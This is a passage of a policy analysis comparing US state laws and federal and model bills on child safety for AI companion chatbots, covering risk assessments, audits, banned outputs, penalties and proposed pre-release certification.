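Adam's Law contains two versions of its audit section, and which one applies depended on whether AB 1405 passed. The version that would have applied if AB 1405 had failed has its own independence rules and requires a signature under penalty of perjury. The version that does apply has neither. The first audits of the biggest chatbots may therefore be governed by little more than the law's requirement that the auditor be an "independent third-party". The state could reduce the problem by opening the registry early, and a cautious company could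 follow the stricter rules voluntarily.

### Three timelines

The table shows how the dates apply to example chatbots, assuming that each admits minors and that its operator has revenue above $500 million and no other companion chatbot.

| Requirement | On the market before July 2027 | Launched in September 2027 | Launched in March 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and measures against the risks | Before the first substantial modification on or after July 1, 2027 | Before launch | Before launch |
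| Protections for minors | From July 1, 2027 | From launch | From launch |
| First test of the controls with children and parents | By January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2028 | Probably by January 1, 2030 |
| First audit | By January 1, 2029 | By January 1, 2029 | Before launch |
| Next regular audit | Two years after the first | Two years after the first | Early 2031 |

A chatbot already on the market needs no assessment unless its operator makes a substantial change. A company could take advantage of this by releasing a major update in June 2027. A developer such as OpenAI, which replaces its models frequently, would still need an assessment soon afterward, but a small companion app that rarely changes its model could go unassessed for much longer.

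A chatbot launched in September 2027 would be assessed before release, but it could be on the market for up to 16 months before any outside auditor examines the company's work. An update in that period might not bring the audit forward, even if the assessment showed a higher risk, because the sentence containing the rule on riskier updates begins "After an initial child safety audit is performed".

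Only the third chatbot needs both an assessment and an audit before release. But an auditor can't see how the company treats real users before launch, so the auditor will mainly check plans, settings and test records. Access to the unreleased chatbot would be more useful for this audit than for the others.

The third timeline would be less certain if the operator already had another companion chatbot. The audit is due before an operator "first makes a companion chatbot publicly available", which could mean each new chatbot or only the operator's first one. If it means only the first, a company such as Google or Meta could release an entirely new companion chatbot in 2029 and leave it unaudited until the company's next regular audit. The provision allowing one audit for a set of comparable chatbots suggests that every chatbot must be covered by an audit, but it doesn't specify when.

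A company with less revenue could launch in March 2029 without an audit. The exemption ends in 2032, after the company's original audit deadline, and there is no grace period, so arranging the audit in 2031 would be prudent.

### What the state and the public will see

The operator must send the attorney general a summary within 30 business days of receiving an audit. The operator writes the summary itself, and a responsible officer attests to its accuracy, though not under penalty of perjury. The public gets only a "high-level summary" of the results, which the operator must post on its website within 90 days.

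The attorney general can obtain the full report "for cause", with reasonable redactions for trade secrets and individual privacy. The report then stays confidential, but the state can use it for enforcement. Earlier versions of the bill would have sent the reports to the attorney general automatically, and some would have required an annual public report on them (CalMatters 2026, version history).

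Parents comparing chatbots will be able to read each company's safety policy and a short summary of its audit, but probably not how often its chatbot failed a test. The law also requires operators to accept incident reports from outsiders, and the attorney general must open a public complaints system by January 1, 2028. Complaints may become the state's main way of discovering that an assessment was inadequate.

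### Penalties

The attorney general and certain local prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 "per affected child" for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. Of these officials, only the attorney general can seek an injunction, which might order a company to withhold a chatbot until it has assessed it. But because companies don't file their assessments, the state will rarely know before a launch that one is missing.

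The penalty for a missing assessment depends on who counts as affected. If 100,000 Californian minors used the chatbot and all of them counted, the maximum for a single negligent violation would be $500 million. If only ten children who came to harm counted, it would be $50,000, which a large company could treat as a small expense.

Families have a narrower right to sue. They can seek damages and an injunction if a child suffers actual harm because the operator violated the rules on crisis protocols, safeguards, default settings, AI disclosures or the 14 prohibited behaviours. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. Adam's Law doesn't let families sue over a skipped risk assessment or audit. But it leaves other legal claims intact, so a family suing for negligence could present the missing assessment as evidence that the operator was careless.

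### Does the law require meaningful testing?

Adam's Law doesn't require simulated minors, multi-turn tests or a minimum number of conversations, and it sets no failure rate that would prevent a launch. It therefore doesn't guarantee the minimum for a meaningful testing requirement: that someone talks to the chatbot as a minor would, that the conversations are long enough to reveal problems, and that a bad result has consequences for the release.

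Supporters can answer that the assessment is only one part of the law. Padilla's office emphasizes that the law makes companies liable for failing to take reasonable measures against harmful outputs and lets families sue. A company that released a chatbot without testing it would struggle to persuade a jury that its measures had been reasonable. Adam Raine's parents called the law "a serious and much needed step forward". Lecher reported that OpenAI, which supported the bill, said it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools".

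Legislators also have good reason not to write a particular benchmark into a statute. Existing benchmarks are imperfect, and one chosen in 2026 could be obsolete by the time the duty starts.

A separate California process might supply better standards. SB 813, which Newsom signed together with AB 1405, lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in measuring AI risks. The state must publish the criteria by January 1, 2028, and applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organization, supported the two bills as "complementary measures", since AB 1405 regulates auditors and SB 813 could improve their methods. Newsom linked both bills to concerns raised by recent AI incidents (Fox-Sowell, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party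 AI auditors*, 2026).

One of these organizations could develop a good test for companion chatbots, with secret scenarios and weeks of simulated use. But no company has to hire one, and a press release on the California State Senate website describes the framework as voluntary. The main incentive is legal, because in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant but not conclusive. A company might pay for a demanding evaluation in the hope that it would help in court.

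The supporters' case explains why the law names no benchmark and sets no pass mark, but it is a less convincing reason for not requiring tests at all. Without agreeing on a benchmark, the legislature could have required each company to run a test of its own choosing that included long conversations with simulated minors, and to send the results to the attorney general before release.

The law leaves much to the company's judgment. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol despite the model's worse results in long simulated conversations about self-harm, arguing in 2026 that trials with real users showed no increase in undesirable replies. If it released a similar model in 2030, it would have to write an assessment first and take reasonable measures against any risk to children that it identified. It could make the same argument again and add that the simulated conversations weren't designed to represent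 minors. If it concluded on those grounds that the risk to children had not increased, it could release the model without a new audit. An auditor might question that conclusion at the next regular audit, up to two years later.

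## What do the other states require?

No state besides California appears to require a company to test a chatbot for harm to minors, assess its risks or submit to an audit before releasing it. In September 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) listed twelve states with companion chatbot laws: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. The number still appears to be twelve in December, since the main additions, Adam's Law and a second New York law, came from states already on the list.

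A broader count would include Tennessee. *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, by the advocacy group Public Citizen, lists two Tennessee laws from 2026, and one of them makes it illegal to train a chatbot to be manipulative. A developer could break that law before release, but the state would need evidence from inside the company to prove it.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah would have required a child safety plan, but all had failed by late June, according to Public Citizen.

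### What most of the laws contain

All twelve states require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Companies usually must have the protocol before they can offer the chatbot, so it is the most common duty before release. As in California, though, it is not a test.

Most of the states also require reasonable measures to protect minors from sexual content, emotional manipulation and rewards for spending more time with the chatbot. Parents usually get some control over privacy settings and screen time. Several laws forbid chatbots from posing as mental-health professionals. Some require companies to publish their crisis protocols, and California and Colorado require annual reports to the state.

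Washington's law is broader than most on disclosure, because companies must prevent a chatbot from claiming to be human to any user, including adults. Oregon's law has the most demanding crisis rule. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a crisis line's number, the company must provide further intervention based on "clinical best practices and expertise". Single-question tests couldn't check this, because the duty begins only after the chatbot's first referral. Oregon doesn't appear to require any test, but a careful company would run conversations in which a simulated user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving the number.

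Connecticut comes closer to regulating the decision to release. Tobey and colleagues explain that a company can't offer a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A company that never looked for a danger can't safely rely on its ignorance, because a court would normally ask what a reasonable company would have foreseen. After two years of lawsuits and published tests, it would be hard to argue that nobody could foresee a companion chatbot discouraging a child from seeking help. But almost any chatbot is capable of a bad reply if a user tries hard enough to get one. Courts will probably have to decide how likely such a reply must be for the ban to apply, and a company with good test results would have a much better argument that its chatbot is allowed.

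### New York's twelve banned features

New York's first law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025. It requires a crisis protocol and a reminder every three hours that the user isn't talking to a human, according to the public radio station WSHU (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter law for minors on October 28, 2026. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for the stricter law, says the legislature passed it unanimously and its sponsors worked on it with Attorney General Letitia James.

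The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, about two months after the signing and six months before California's risk assessments begin. It covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", so general assistants are included. The text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bans twelve "unsafe" features for minors:

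- suggesting that the chatbot is a human or living character, or feels human emotions
- claiming a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority
- presenting personal opinions or making emotional appeals
- flattery or sycophancy
- raising the user's emotions, except in direct response to what the user wrote
- using information about the user's health or personal life from a previous session or from more than 12 hours ago
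- deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical and non-sentient nature
- encouraging or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or substance abuse
- encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professionals and appropriate adults
- putting engagement ahead of the chatbot's own safety guardrails
- producing or facilitating sexually explicit material
- any other feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors, if the attorney general adds it by regulation

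Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called New York's law "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in ..." (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). But Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the privacy association IAPP that several terms are broad or undefined, and that the line between ordinary conversation and prohibited behaviour is unclear (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). For instance, a chatbot that plays Abraham Lincoln for a history class seems to fall under the first ban. The exemption for research and technical help applies only if the chatbot can't respond on other topics.

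Two of the bans could make a chatbot less safe. In the earlier example, a 15-year-old asks about sleep and discloses her self-harm only if asked. Under SAFE-Teen's scenarios, which clinicians wrote, a chatbot should find this out, but a question about her feelings might go beyond "a direct response to a user prompt". New York's earlier law stays in force, so a company could defend the question as part of its crisis protocol, though that defence is weaker when the teenager hasn't yet mentioned any distress.

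The ban on using older personal information has a similar problem. It should limit the kind of memory that Megan Garcia objected to in her Senate testimony, but read literally, it could also stop a company from combining warning signs across several conversations to recognize that a teenager is in danger. The attorney general can issue rules to carry out the law, and exceptions for crisis detection would be a good first step.

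### Age checks and penalties in New York

A company may offer the banned features only if it doesn't know the user is a minor and has checked the user's age by an approved method. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council, which represents employers in New York, objected to an earlier version of the bill, arguing that compulsory age checks contradict a definition of minors that depends on the company's "actual knowledge". The wording is awkward, but it seems fairly clear that a company that never checks ages would have to switch off the features for everyone, because it fails the age-check condition even if it has no actual knowledge of any minors.

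Companies must follow the state's existing age-assurance rules for social media once those rules take effect. Until then, they must offer at least two ways to check age, including one that either doesn't rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. They can accept a user's word only if the user claims to be a minor. They must normally delete the information used for the check as soon as it is over.

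Only the attorney general can sue under the new law. The maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, and a court can also award damages, take away profits or order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Levy reports that a court could shut down the chatbot. The attorney general can also sue a company that is "about to" break the law. In principle, this allows the state to stop a dangerous launch, but the law doesn't require companies to give the state anything that would reveal the danger.

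### Does a ban force companies to test?

The New York law doesn't require testing, but a company can't tell whether its chatbot complies without running test conversations. The law also provides no defence for a company that took reasonable measures, so failures cost more than they would under a law that requires only reasonable care.

If Pip, an imaginary companion chatbot, had a million conversations with minors in New York and encouraged secrecy in 1 of every 2,000, it would give a banned reply in 500 of them. If a court treated each of those conversations as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $12.5 million. A test costs a small fraction of that, so Pip's maker should run one.

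Testing can't eliminate the company's risk, however. Even a large test with no failures can't rule out rare ones, and the law gives no express credit for having run the test, though a judge could consider it when choosing a penalty below the maximum. The company might also argue that a reply this rare isn't a "design feature", the law's term for what it bans. If courts accept that argument, the state would need to show a pattern, probably by running its own tests.

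The ban also lets each company decide what to test and when. Companies would probably test first for violations that are easy to prove, such as sexual content or a claim to be human. Flattery is harder to test for, because the law's rule isn't exact enough for a grader to tell whether "great question" counts. Two companies could write different grading rules and both report good results.

Some companies may find it cheaper to make the chatbot avoid emotional subjects with minors altogether. New York's list gives them no reason to test whether this avoidance leaves a distressed teenager without help.

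### Colorado's draft rules

Colorado's law, signed in May 2026, also takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers publicly available AI systems that mainly simulate human conversation. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), companies' main duties are to estimate users' ages, protect minors from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence, and report to the attorney general each year on their suicide protocols.

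Parents from the group Blue Rising object that terms such as "technically feasible" and "reasonable" leave too much to the companies (Wilson, 2026, *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado*). Attorney General Phil Weiser's office has since tried to define them. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would have the state consider whether a company had periodically tested its safeguards "using realistic scenarios involving minors", whether the safeguards still worked after model updates, and whether the company had promptly fixed any weaknesses.

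For emotional dependence, the draft lists what such tests should look for:

- suggesting that the chatbot is human
- claiming to be in a romantic relationship with the minor
- encouraging the minor to withdraw from trusted adults
- encouraging secrecy
- presenting the chatbot as the child's main or preferred relationship
- using guilt, loneliness or distress to keep the conversation going

This is the closest any state other than California has come to a testing standard, and in some ways it is more specific than Adam's Law. But testing is only one factor the state would consider, so failing to test wouldn't automatically break the rules. The tests also have to be periodic rather than completed before release, and the draft sets no number of conversations or pass mark. The draft is stricter about age estimation, for which companies must use a tested method with measured accuracy. Pip's maker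 would therefore need proof that its age check can recognize a 14-year-old, but it wouldn't need equivalent proof of how Pip talks to her.

The annual report could be more useful than the testing factors. Companies would have to describe how they test their crisis protocols, how they measure reliability, and how the results have changed over time. They would also have to report how often they found that minors had received sexual content. The state could demand the underlying records or a demonstration, and the company would have 30 days to comply. California's attorney general, by contrast, will receive only a summary of each audit unless there is cause to demand more.

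Under Colorado's draft, companies would report the share of crisis referrals that went to users who really showed signs of suicide or self-harm. This figure leaves out missed cases, so a chatbot that referred only ten of 1,000 users in danger would score 100% if all ten referrals were correct. Companies would also explain how they identify cases they missed, which would be much more informative.

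The details may have changed, because the state issued a revised draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, didn't expect the final rules until shortly before January 1 and, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), asked for at least twelve months to comply. The state has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but the Chamber objects that this promise isn't binding. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organizations want stronger rules.

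A company might also challenge the rules in court. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* acknowledges that the legislature didn't instruct the attorney general to write rules for chatbots. But the legislature did let the attorney general choose additional measures of safeguards' effectiveness for the annual report, so the reporting requirements are probably safer from a challenge than the list of testing factors.

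### Rules on outputs and rules on process

The table compares the twelve states. In the age column, "generally no" means the protections usually apply only when a company knows or has reason to know that a user is a minor.

| State | Main duties before or at release | Outside check and enforcement | Must the company determine age? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Crisis protocol; risk assessment from July 2027 | Audits of the largest companies by 2029; attorney general, local prosecutors and some families can sue | Yes, or protect everyone as a minor | January 2026; new duties in 2027 |
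| New York | Crisis protocol; no banned features for minors from 2027 | No audit; attorney general can sue | Yes, or switch off the banned features for everyone | November 2025; January 1, 2027 |
| Colorado | Crisis protocol and safeguards for minors | No audit; attorney general enforces and receives annual reports | Yes, by estimating it | January 1, 2027 |
| Connecticut | Crisis protocol; no foreseeable capacity for listed harms to minors | No audit | Generally no | 2027 |
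| Georgia | Crisis protocol with escalation | No audit | Yes, in proportion to the risk of access to sexual features | 2027 |
| Oregon | Crisis protocol based on clinical practice | No audit | Generally no | 2027 |
| Washington | Crisis protocol; no claims to be human | No audit | Generally no | 2027 |
| Hawaii | Crisis protocol with evidence-based measurement | No audit | Generally no | In effect by September 2026 |
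| Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | Crisis protocol and safeguards for minors | No audit | Generally no | 2027 |
| Rhode Island | Crisis protocol | No audit | No special duties for minors | 2027 |

New York mainly regulates what a chatbot may write to a minor. California's risk assessments and audits cover what a company must do to find and reduce dangers. Adam's Law also restricts what a chatbot may write, but it generally requires reasonable measures to prevent bad replies rather than banning them outright.

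An output rule has the advantage of defining what counts as a failure. If Pip tells a child to keep a secret from her parents, New York doesn't have to argue that the company's paperwork was inadequate. State investigators could open accounts as teenagers, as Common Sense Media did with ChatGPT, and start collecting evidence the day Pip launches. They wouldn't have to wait for a child to be harmed, but children could be using Pip while they test it.

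A process rule can produce evidence earlier, because the company has to examine the chatbot before the public uses it. But the quality of that evidence depends on how well the company does the examination, and a regulator can act on the results only if it receives them. California requires the assessment before release but doesn't require the company to file it. Colorado would receive detailed information about testing, but only in annual reports on chatbots already in use.

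So none of the twelve states will routinely see test results before minors start using a chatbot. A state could change this by combining California's deadline with Colorado's reporting. It could use a list of banned outputs like New York's to decide which replies count as failures, but it would first need to define the vague terms and make an exception for questions that might reveal a child in danger.

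## What would the proposals not yet enacted require?

The strictest proposal, the *Safe AI for Kids Act*, would let a state keep a chatbot off the market until it had passed an outside test. It is a July 2026 model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and any state legislature could adopt it. None of the several chatbot bills in Congress would go this far, and most don't require any testing.

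### The Future of Life Institute's bill

The bill covers any conversational AI system offered to the general public or to an audience likely to include minors, so it applies to general assistants as well as companions. Before release, an evaluator would have to certify that the chatbot met state standards on at least five kinds of harm to minors:

- mental-health harms, including suicidal thoughts, eating disorders, substance use, emotional dependency and grooming
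- physical harm, including self-harm, violence towards others and child sexual abuse material
- misuse of minors' data
- features and interfaces unsuited to the user's age
- financial exploitation

An evaluator could test for many of these harms by talking to the chatbot. But checking how a company handles data means inspecting its systems, so the bill requires the company to provide any systems, data, documents and staff the evaluator needs. Adam's Law guarantees auditors access only to documents.

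For Pip, the imaginary companion chatbot for ages 13 and over, a state agency would first write the standards after consulting child-development experts, AI safety researchers and clinicians who treat adolescents. The agency would pick an evaluator from a roster of at least five. Pip's maker would pay a fee, scaled to the company's size, into a state fund, which would pay the evaluator. After two consecutive evaluations by the same evaluator, the agency would have to assign a different one. Evaluators would have little reason to be lenient, because the company could not choose them or pay them directly.

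The evaluator would use simulated minors of different ages to hold long conversations with Pip, and would try to get around its safeguards. It would have to do this separately from any testing by the company. The company could release Pip only if it met the standards. The state would publish the evaluator's report. Pip would need a new evaluation at least once a year and after any substantive change, including a change to its model, content policies, safety filters or data practices.

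The bill sets no passing score. The agency would have to decide whether Pip could still pass if it promised to keep a secret in two of 200 conversations, or only if it never did.

Certification would not protect a company from lawsuits. The bill makes companies liable for any actual injury their chatbot causes a user, even if they took all reasonable care. It also suggests minimum penalties of $7,500 for a negligent violation, $25,000 for a knowing one and $50,000 for one that harms a minor, and each affected minor can be counted separately. If Pip's maker negligently released the chatbot without a certificate and 100,000 minors used it, the penalty could be at least $750 million. Under Adam's Law, the maximum for a negligent violation affecting the same number of minors would be $500 million, and a judge could choose far less.

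The timetable doesn't work as written. The law would take effect on January 1, and companies would have three months to submit chatbots already on the market for evaluation. But the agency would have 180 days to publish the standards, so evaluators might have to start work without them. New chatbots couldn't launch without meeting the standards, so the state could end up banning all new chatbots for as long as six months. Starting both deadlines on the day the agency publishes its standards would solve the problem.

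The bill's privacy rules might also hinder safety work. They forbid companies from using minors' conversations for "model training", which the bill defines to include aligning a model and evaluating it for improvement. If Pip mishandled a real conversation with a suicidal 14-year-old, its maker might not be allowed to use that conversation to fix the fault.

### A bill that relies on monthly checks

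Another model bill, *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), avoids that mistake by defining training to exclude testing for and correcting risks to users. The bill, written by staff at the Consumer Federation of America, EPIC and Fairplay, all advocacy groups, would protect adults as well as minors.

Companies would have to assess their chatbots for emotional dependence, compulsive use and three severe outcomes: death, a suicide attempt, or a psychiatric emergency that needs urgent treatment. The state attorney general would choose the measurements, and companies would have to publish information about the results at least every quarter. They would also have to switch off, for minors, any feature that created an unreasonable risk of these harms, but they would not have to do any of this before release.

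Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced a federal version in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026) would require an assessment at least once a month, using measurements chosen by the FTC. Monthly checks could catch a harmful update months before a yearly audit would. They could also detect dependence that develops slowly, if the FTC chose measurements based on real use. But children could be using a dangerous new chatbot for weeks before its first assessment.

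The federal version relies heavily on lawsuits. If a company left a dangerous feature switched on for minors and a user was severely harmed, the user or family could claim at least $250,000 on top of actual damages. Injured users could also recover their actual losses even from a company that had taken all reasonable care. The Office of Congresswoman Valerie Foushee's *Reps. Foushee, Casar Introduce Legislation to Protect Children and Americans’ Privacy* (2026) describes the bill as requiring "Chatbot Safety Assessments", which is accurate but could easily mislead readers into thinking that the assessments come before release.

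### The SAFE KIDS Act

The federal bill most like Adam's Law comes from Senators John Curtis, a Republican from Utah, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California. They unveiled it on June 23, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* would require a company to assess a chatbot's risks to children before making it available to them, before releasing a materially different version or feature, and every year. The assessment must cover the likelihood of each harm and how it differs between age groups. It must also consider data from actual use. A new product has no such data, so a careful company would have to run tests instead, although the bill doesn't expressly require them. The bill does require the company to take reasonable measures against the risks before release.

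The company would have to publish the risks it found along with its safeguards, so parents would learn more than they will under California's law.

An independent auditor would test the chatbot's actual replies once a year, using test accounts and following FTC standards for adversarial testing. This would clearly improve on Adam's Law, and the bill has no exemption for smaller companies. But the bill sets no pass mark. It also doesn't tie the audit to a release, so Pip could be on the market for up to a year before an outsider tested it.

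The rules on auditors' independence may be too strict to work. An auditor can't have received money from "a provider of an AI chatbot" in the previous three years, and must certify that it won't receive any during the audit. But the chatbot company has to bear the cost of the audit, so the bill, read literally, forbids a payment it also requires. Even if the FTC made an exception for the current fee, an auditor paid by one company would have to wait three years before auditing another, so the country would need roughly three auditors for every chatbot company. The sponsors probably meant to exclude only auditors with other financial ties to the industry, and a short amendment could make that clear.

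The FTC would receive the full audit reports and keep them confidential, but it would publish summaries and an annual overview of the industry. Approved researchers could study the data if they agreed not to identify any company, so they could report how many chatbots encouraged disordered eating but not which ones.

A company that failed to maintain a required safeguard would face a penalty of $1,000 per violation per user. It's unclear whether lacking a risk assessment would count as such a failure, but the FTC could still seek its ordinary penalties.

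### Federal bills without a test

Senator Ed Markey's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) would regulate design and data instead. It would direct the FTC to ban rewards for frequent use, most push notifications, and imitations of human contact such as typing bubbles. A chatbot could use what a minor had told it only during the current session, and only for a period limited by the FTC. Parents could sue. One of the bill's findings is that safeguards deteriorate in long conversations, but the bill wouldn't require anyone to test for this. It would let companies use minors' data to identify and fix risks, and would authorize $50 million a year for research from 2027 to 2030.

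Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act (U.S. Senate, *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025*, 2025) would bar minors from using AI companions. The Judiciary Committee sent an amended version to the full Senate in May 2026. Companies would have to freeze each existing companion account until its user proved they were an adult. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $250,000.

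The GUARD Act would also make it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it draws minors into sexual conversations or induces them to kill themselves. Hawley's original version would also have punished companies that disregarded a risk of sexual conversations. That would have given companies more reason to test, because a company that never looks for a risk may be disregarding it. The amended bill also prevents the US attorney general from adding requirements that the bill doesn't expressly authorize, which seems to rule out a testing rule. Minors could still use chatbots that aren't companions, and the bill wouldn't require testing of those either.

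The CHATBOT Act, from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, gives most of the responsibility to parents. According to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*, a company that knew a user was under 13 would have to require a family account, which would let parents limit time, turn off notifications and block payments. Teenagers would need a parent's consent to open an account. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* adds that companies would have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from giving minors obscene content or materially assisting suicide. The committee's summary mentions no test or risk assessment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026).

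Senators Jon Husted and Andy Kim introduced another companion chatbot bill in July. According to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026), it would require safeguards that parents can use and bar chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children.

None of these bills appears to have become law by December 2026. Any that don't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

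The House passed a package of children's online safety bills in June, by 267 votes to 117. The package left out a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators consider this duty essential. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) identified a competing Senate bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, as the main obstacle. A Senate committee unanimously approved that bill on August 5, but *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) noted that the two chambers still had to work out their differences. The committee advanced four bills that day, including protections against chatbots, and several senators have called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids'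 Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House has offered to trade online safety laws for a block on state AI laws.

### Comparing the testing rules

Only three of these proposals include a duty to test or assess chatbots.

| | Future of Life Institute model bill | SAFE KIDS Act | People-First Chatbot Act |
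|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Evaluator assigned by the state | Company assesses risks; independent auditor tests replies | Company, using FTC measurements |
| Before release? | Yes, with certification | Risk assessment and safeguards, but no express test | No |
| Pass mark | State agency sets it | None | None |
| Publication | Evaluation reports | Risks found and safeguards; audit summary | Information on the results every quarter |
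| When to repeat | After any substantive change, and yearly | Assessment before a materially different version and yearly; audit yearly | Monthly |
| Enforcement | State attorney general and injured people | FTC | FTC, state attorneys general and injured people |

The other bills don't provide for a tester, a pass mark or a trigger for retesting. Markey's bill would let the FTC, states and parents sue, but under the GUARD Act only the US attorney general could seek penalties, and states could only ask a court to stop a violation.

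### How the US tests toys

Toys offer a precedent for certification. In 2007, companies recalled millions of toys, many because of lead paint, and Congress responded the next year with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act. Before selling a product designed mainly for children aged 12 or under, the manufacturer or importer must have samples tested by an outside laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission has accepted. If the samples pass, the company issues a certificate. It must have the product retested after any material change, and periodically if it keeps making it.

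Under this law, a manufacturer has to produce evidence that a doll meets the safety rules. The government can keep the doll off the shelves without showing that it has poisoned a child. Recalls for lead fell sharply in the years that followed, although manufacturers and retailers had also tightened their own checks. Supporters of certification want a similar rule for chatbots.

The analogy is weakest after the sale. If a doll passes the lead test, other dolls made from the same materials should pass too, and they won't contain more lead a year later. But Pip's maker can replace the model on every child's phone overnight. With its memory switched on, Pip also adapts to each child, so no two children use quite the same product.

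The danger is also harder to measure than lead, which a laboratory can report in parts per million and compare with a legal limit. The result of testing Pip depends on who plays the child, how long the conversation lasts and how the grader interprets the rule.

The toy law also leaves out products made for general use, such as ordinary pens, which don't need third-party testing as children's products even though children use them every day. ChatGPT is also made for general use, but the Future of Life Institute's bill would still cover it.

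Chatbots are easier to fix after release than toys. A recalled toy may stay in a cupboard for years, whereas a company can often restore an earlier version of a chatbot for all its users within hours. That makes testing after release more useful for chatbots than for toys. But restoring an earlier version helps only once someone has noticed the problem, which may take months if the harm is growing dependence.

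Winters and colleagues prefer to compare chatbots to chargers that catch fire and airbags that fail to open. American carmakers certify their own cars and don't need government approval before sale, but they face recalls and lawsuits if something goes wrong. The airbag comparison therefore supports holding companies liable, as their bill does, more than it supports certification.

### Who should decide on release?

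The best reason for certification is that the company that profits from a release would no longer decide alone whether to go ahead. OpenAI decided for itself that GPT-5.6 Sol's worse results on self-harm didn't justify holding the model back. Under certification, it would have had to convince an evaluator that the model met a pass mark the state had published in advance.

Certification would also prevent companies from choosing a benchmark because their model scores well on it, and it would bind start-ups that have too little money to be deterred by lawsuits.

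Setting the pass mark is the hardest part. Even with instructions for teenage users, the chatbots in the SAFE-Teen benchmark had an overall failure rate of 24.9%. A state that allowed only 5% might remove many chatbots that mostly help their users, while a state that allowed 30% would approve chatbots that often ignore warning signs. No study has found a failure rate that separates safe products from dangerous ones, but the bill gives the agency 180 days to choose one.

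The agency wouldn't need to set a pass mark for every harm at once, however. It could start with failures that almost nobody would defend, such as sexual role-play with a 13-year-old or instructions for suicide, and allow almost none of them. For emotional dependence, where experts disagree more, it could set a low bar at first and publish the scores. Certification seems justified now for the first kind of harm, but for emotional dependence it would mostly enforce the agency's guesses.

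### Small companies

A start-up could afford an automated test more easily than participants in the debate suggest. Running 6,000 simulated conversations on VERA-MH would cost about $6,600. If a clinician then spent 15 minutes on each of 200 suspicious transcripts at $150 an hour, the review would add $7,500, for a total of about $14,000. Repeating both every month would cost about $170,000 a year.

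A full evaluation would cost more, because it would cover more harms and age groups, simulate weeks of use and include an inspection of the company's data practices. OpenAI could easily afford this, but a company with three employees might give up on releasing its chatbot. The law could therefore reduce competition for the large companies it was meant to restrain.

The toy law shows that this danger is real. Small toymakers complained that testing could put them out of business. In 2011 Congress excused very small manufacturers from some third-party tests, but not from those for lead paint or for small parts that could choke a toddler.

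States could treat chatbots the same way, requiring a short, cheap test on suicide and sexual content for the smallest companies and a full evaluation for the rest. This would be safer than exempting small companies, since a child can become just as attached to a start-up's chatbot. The institute's bill reduces the burden differently, by scaling fees to company size and adding public money to the fund.

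### Finding enough evaluators

If 100 chatbots needed certification in a state with the minimum of five evaluators, each evaluator would have 20 chatbots a year, or about two and a half weeks for each. If every chatbot changed substantively once a month, each evaluator would have 240 evaluations a year, almost one per working day, which would be too little time to simulate a month-long relationship.

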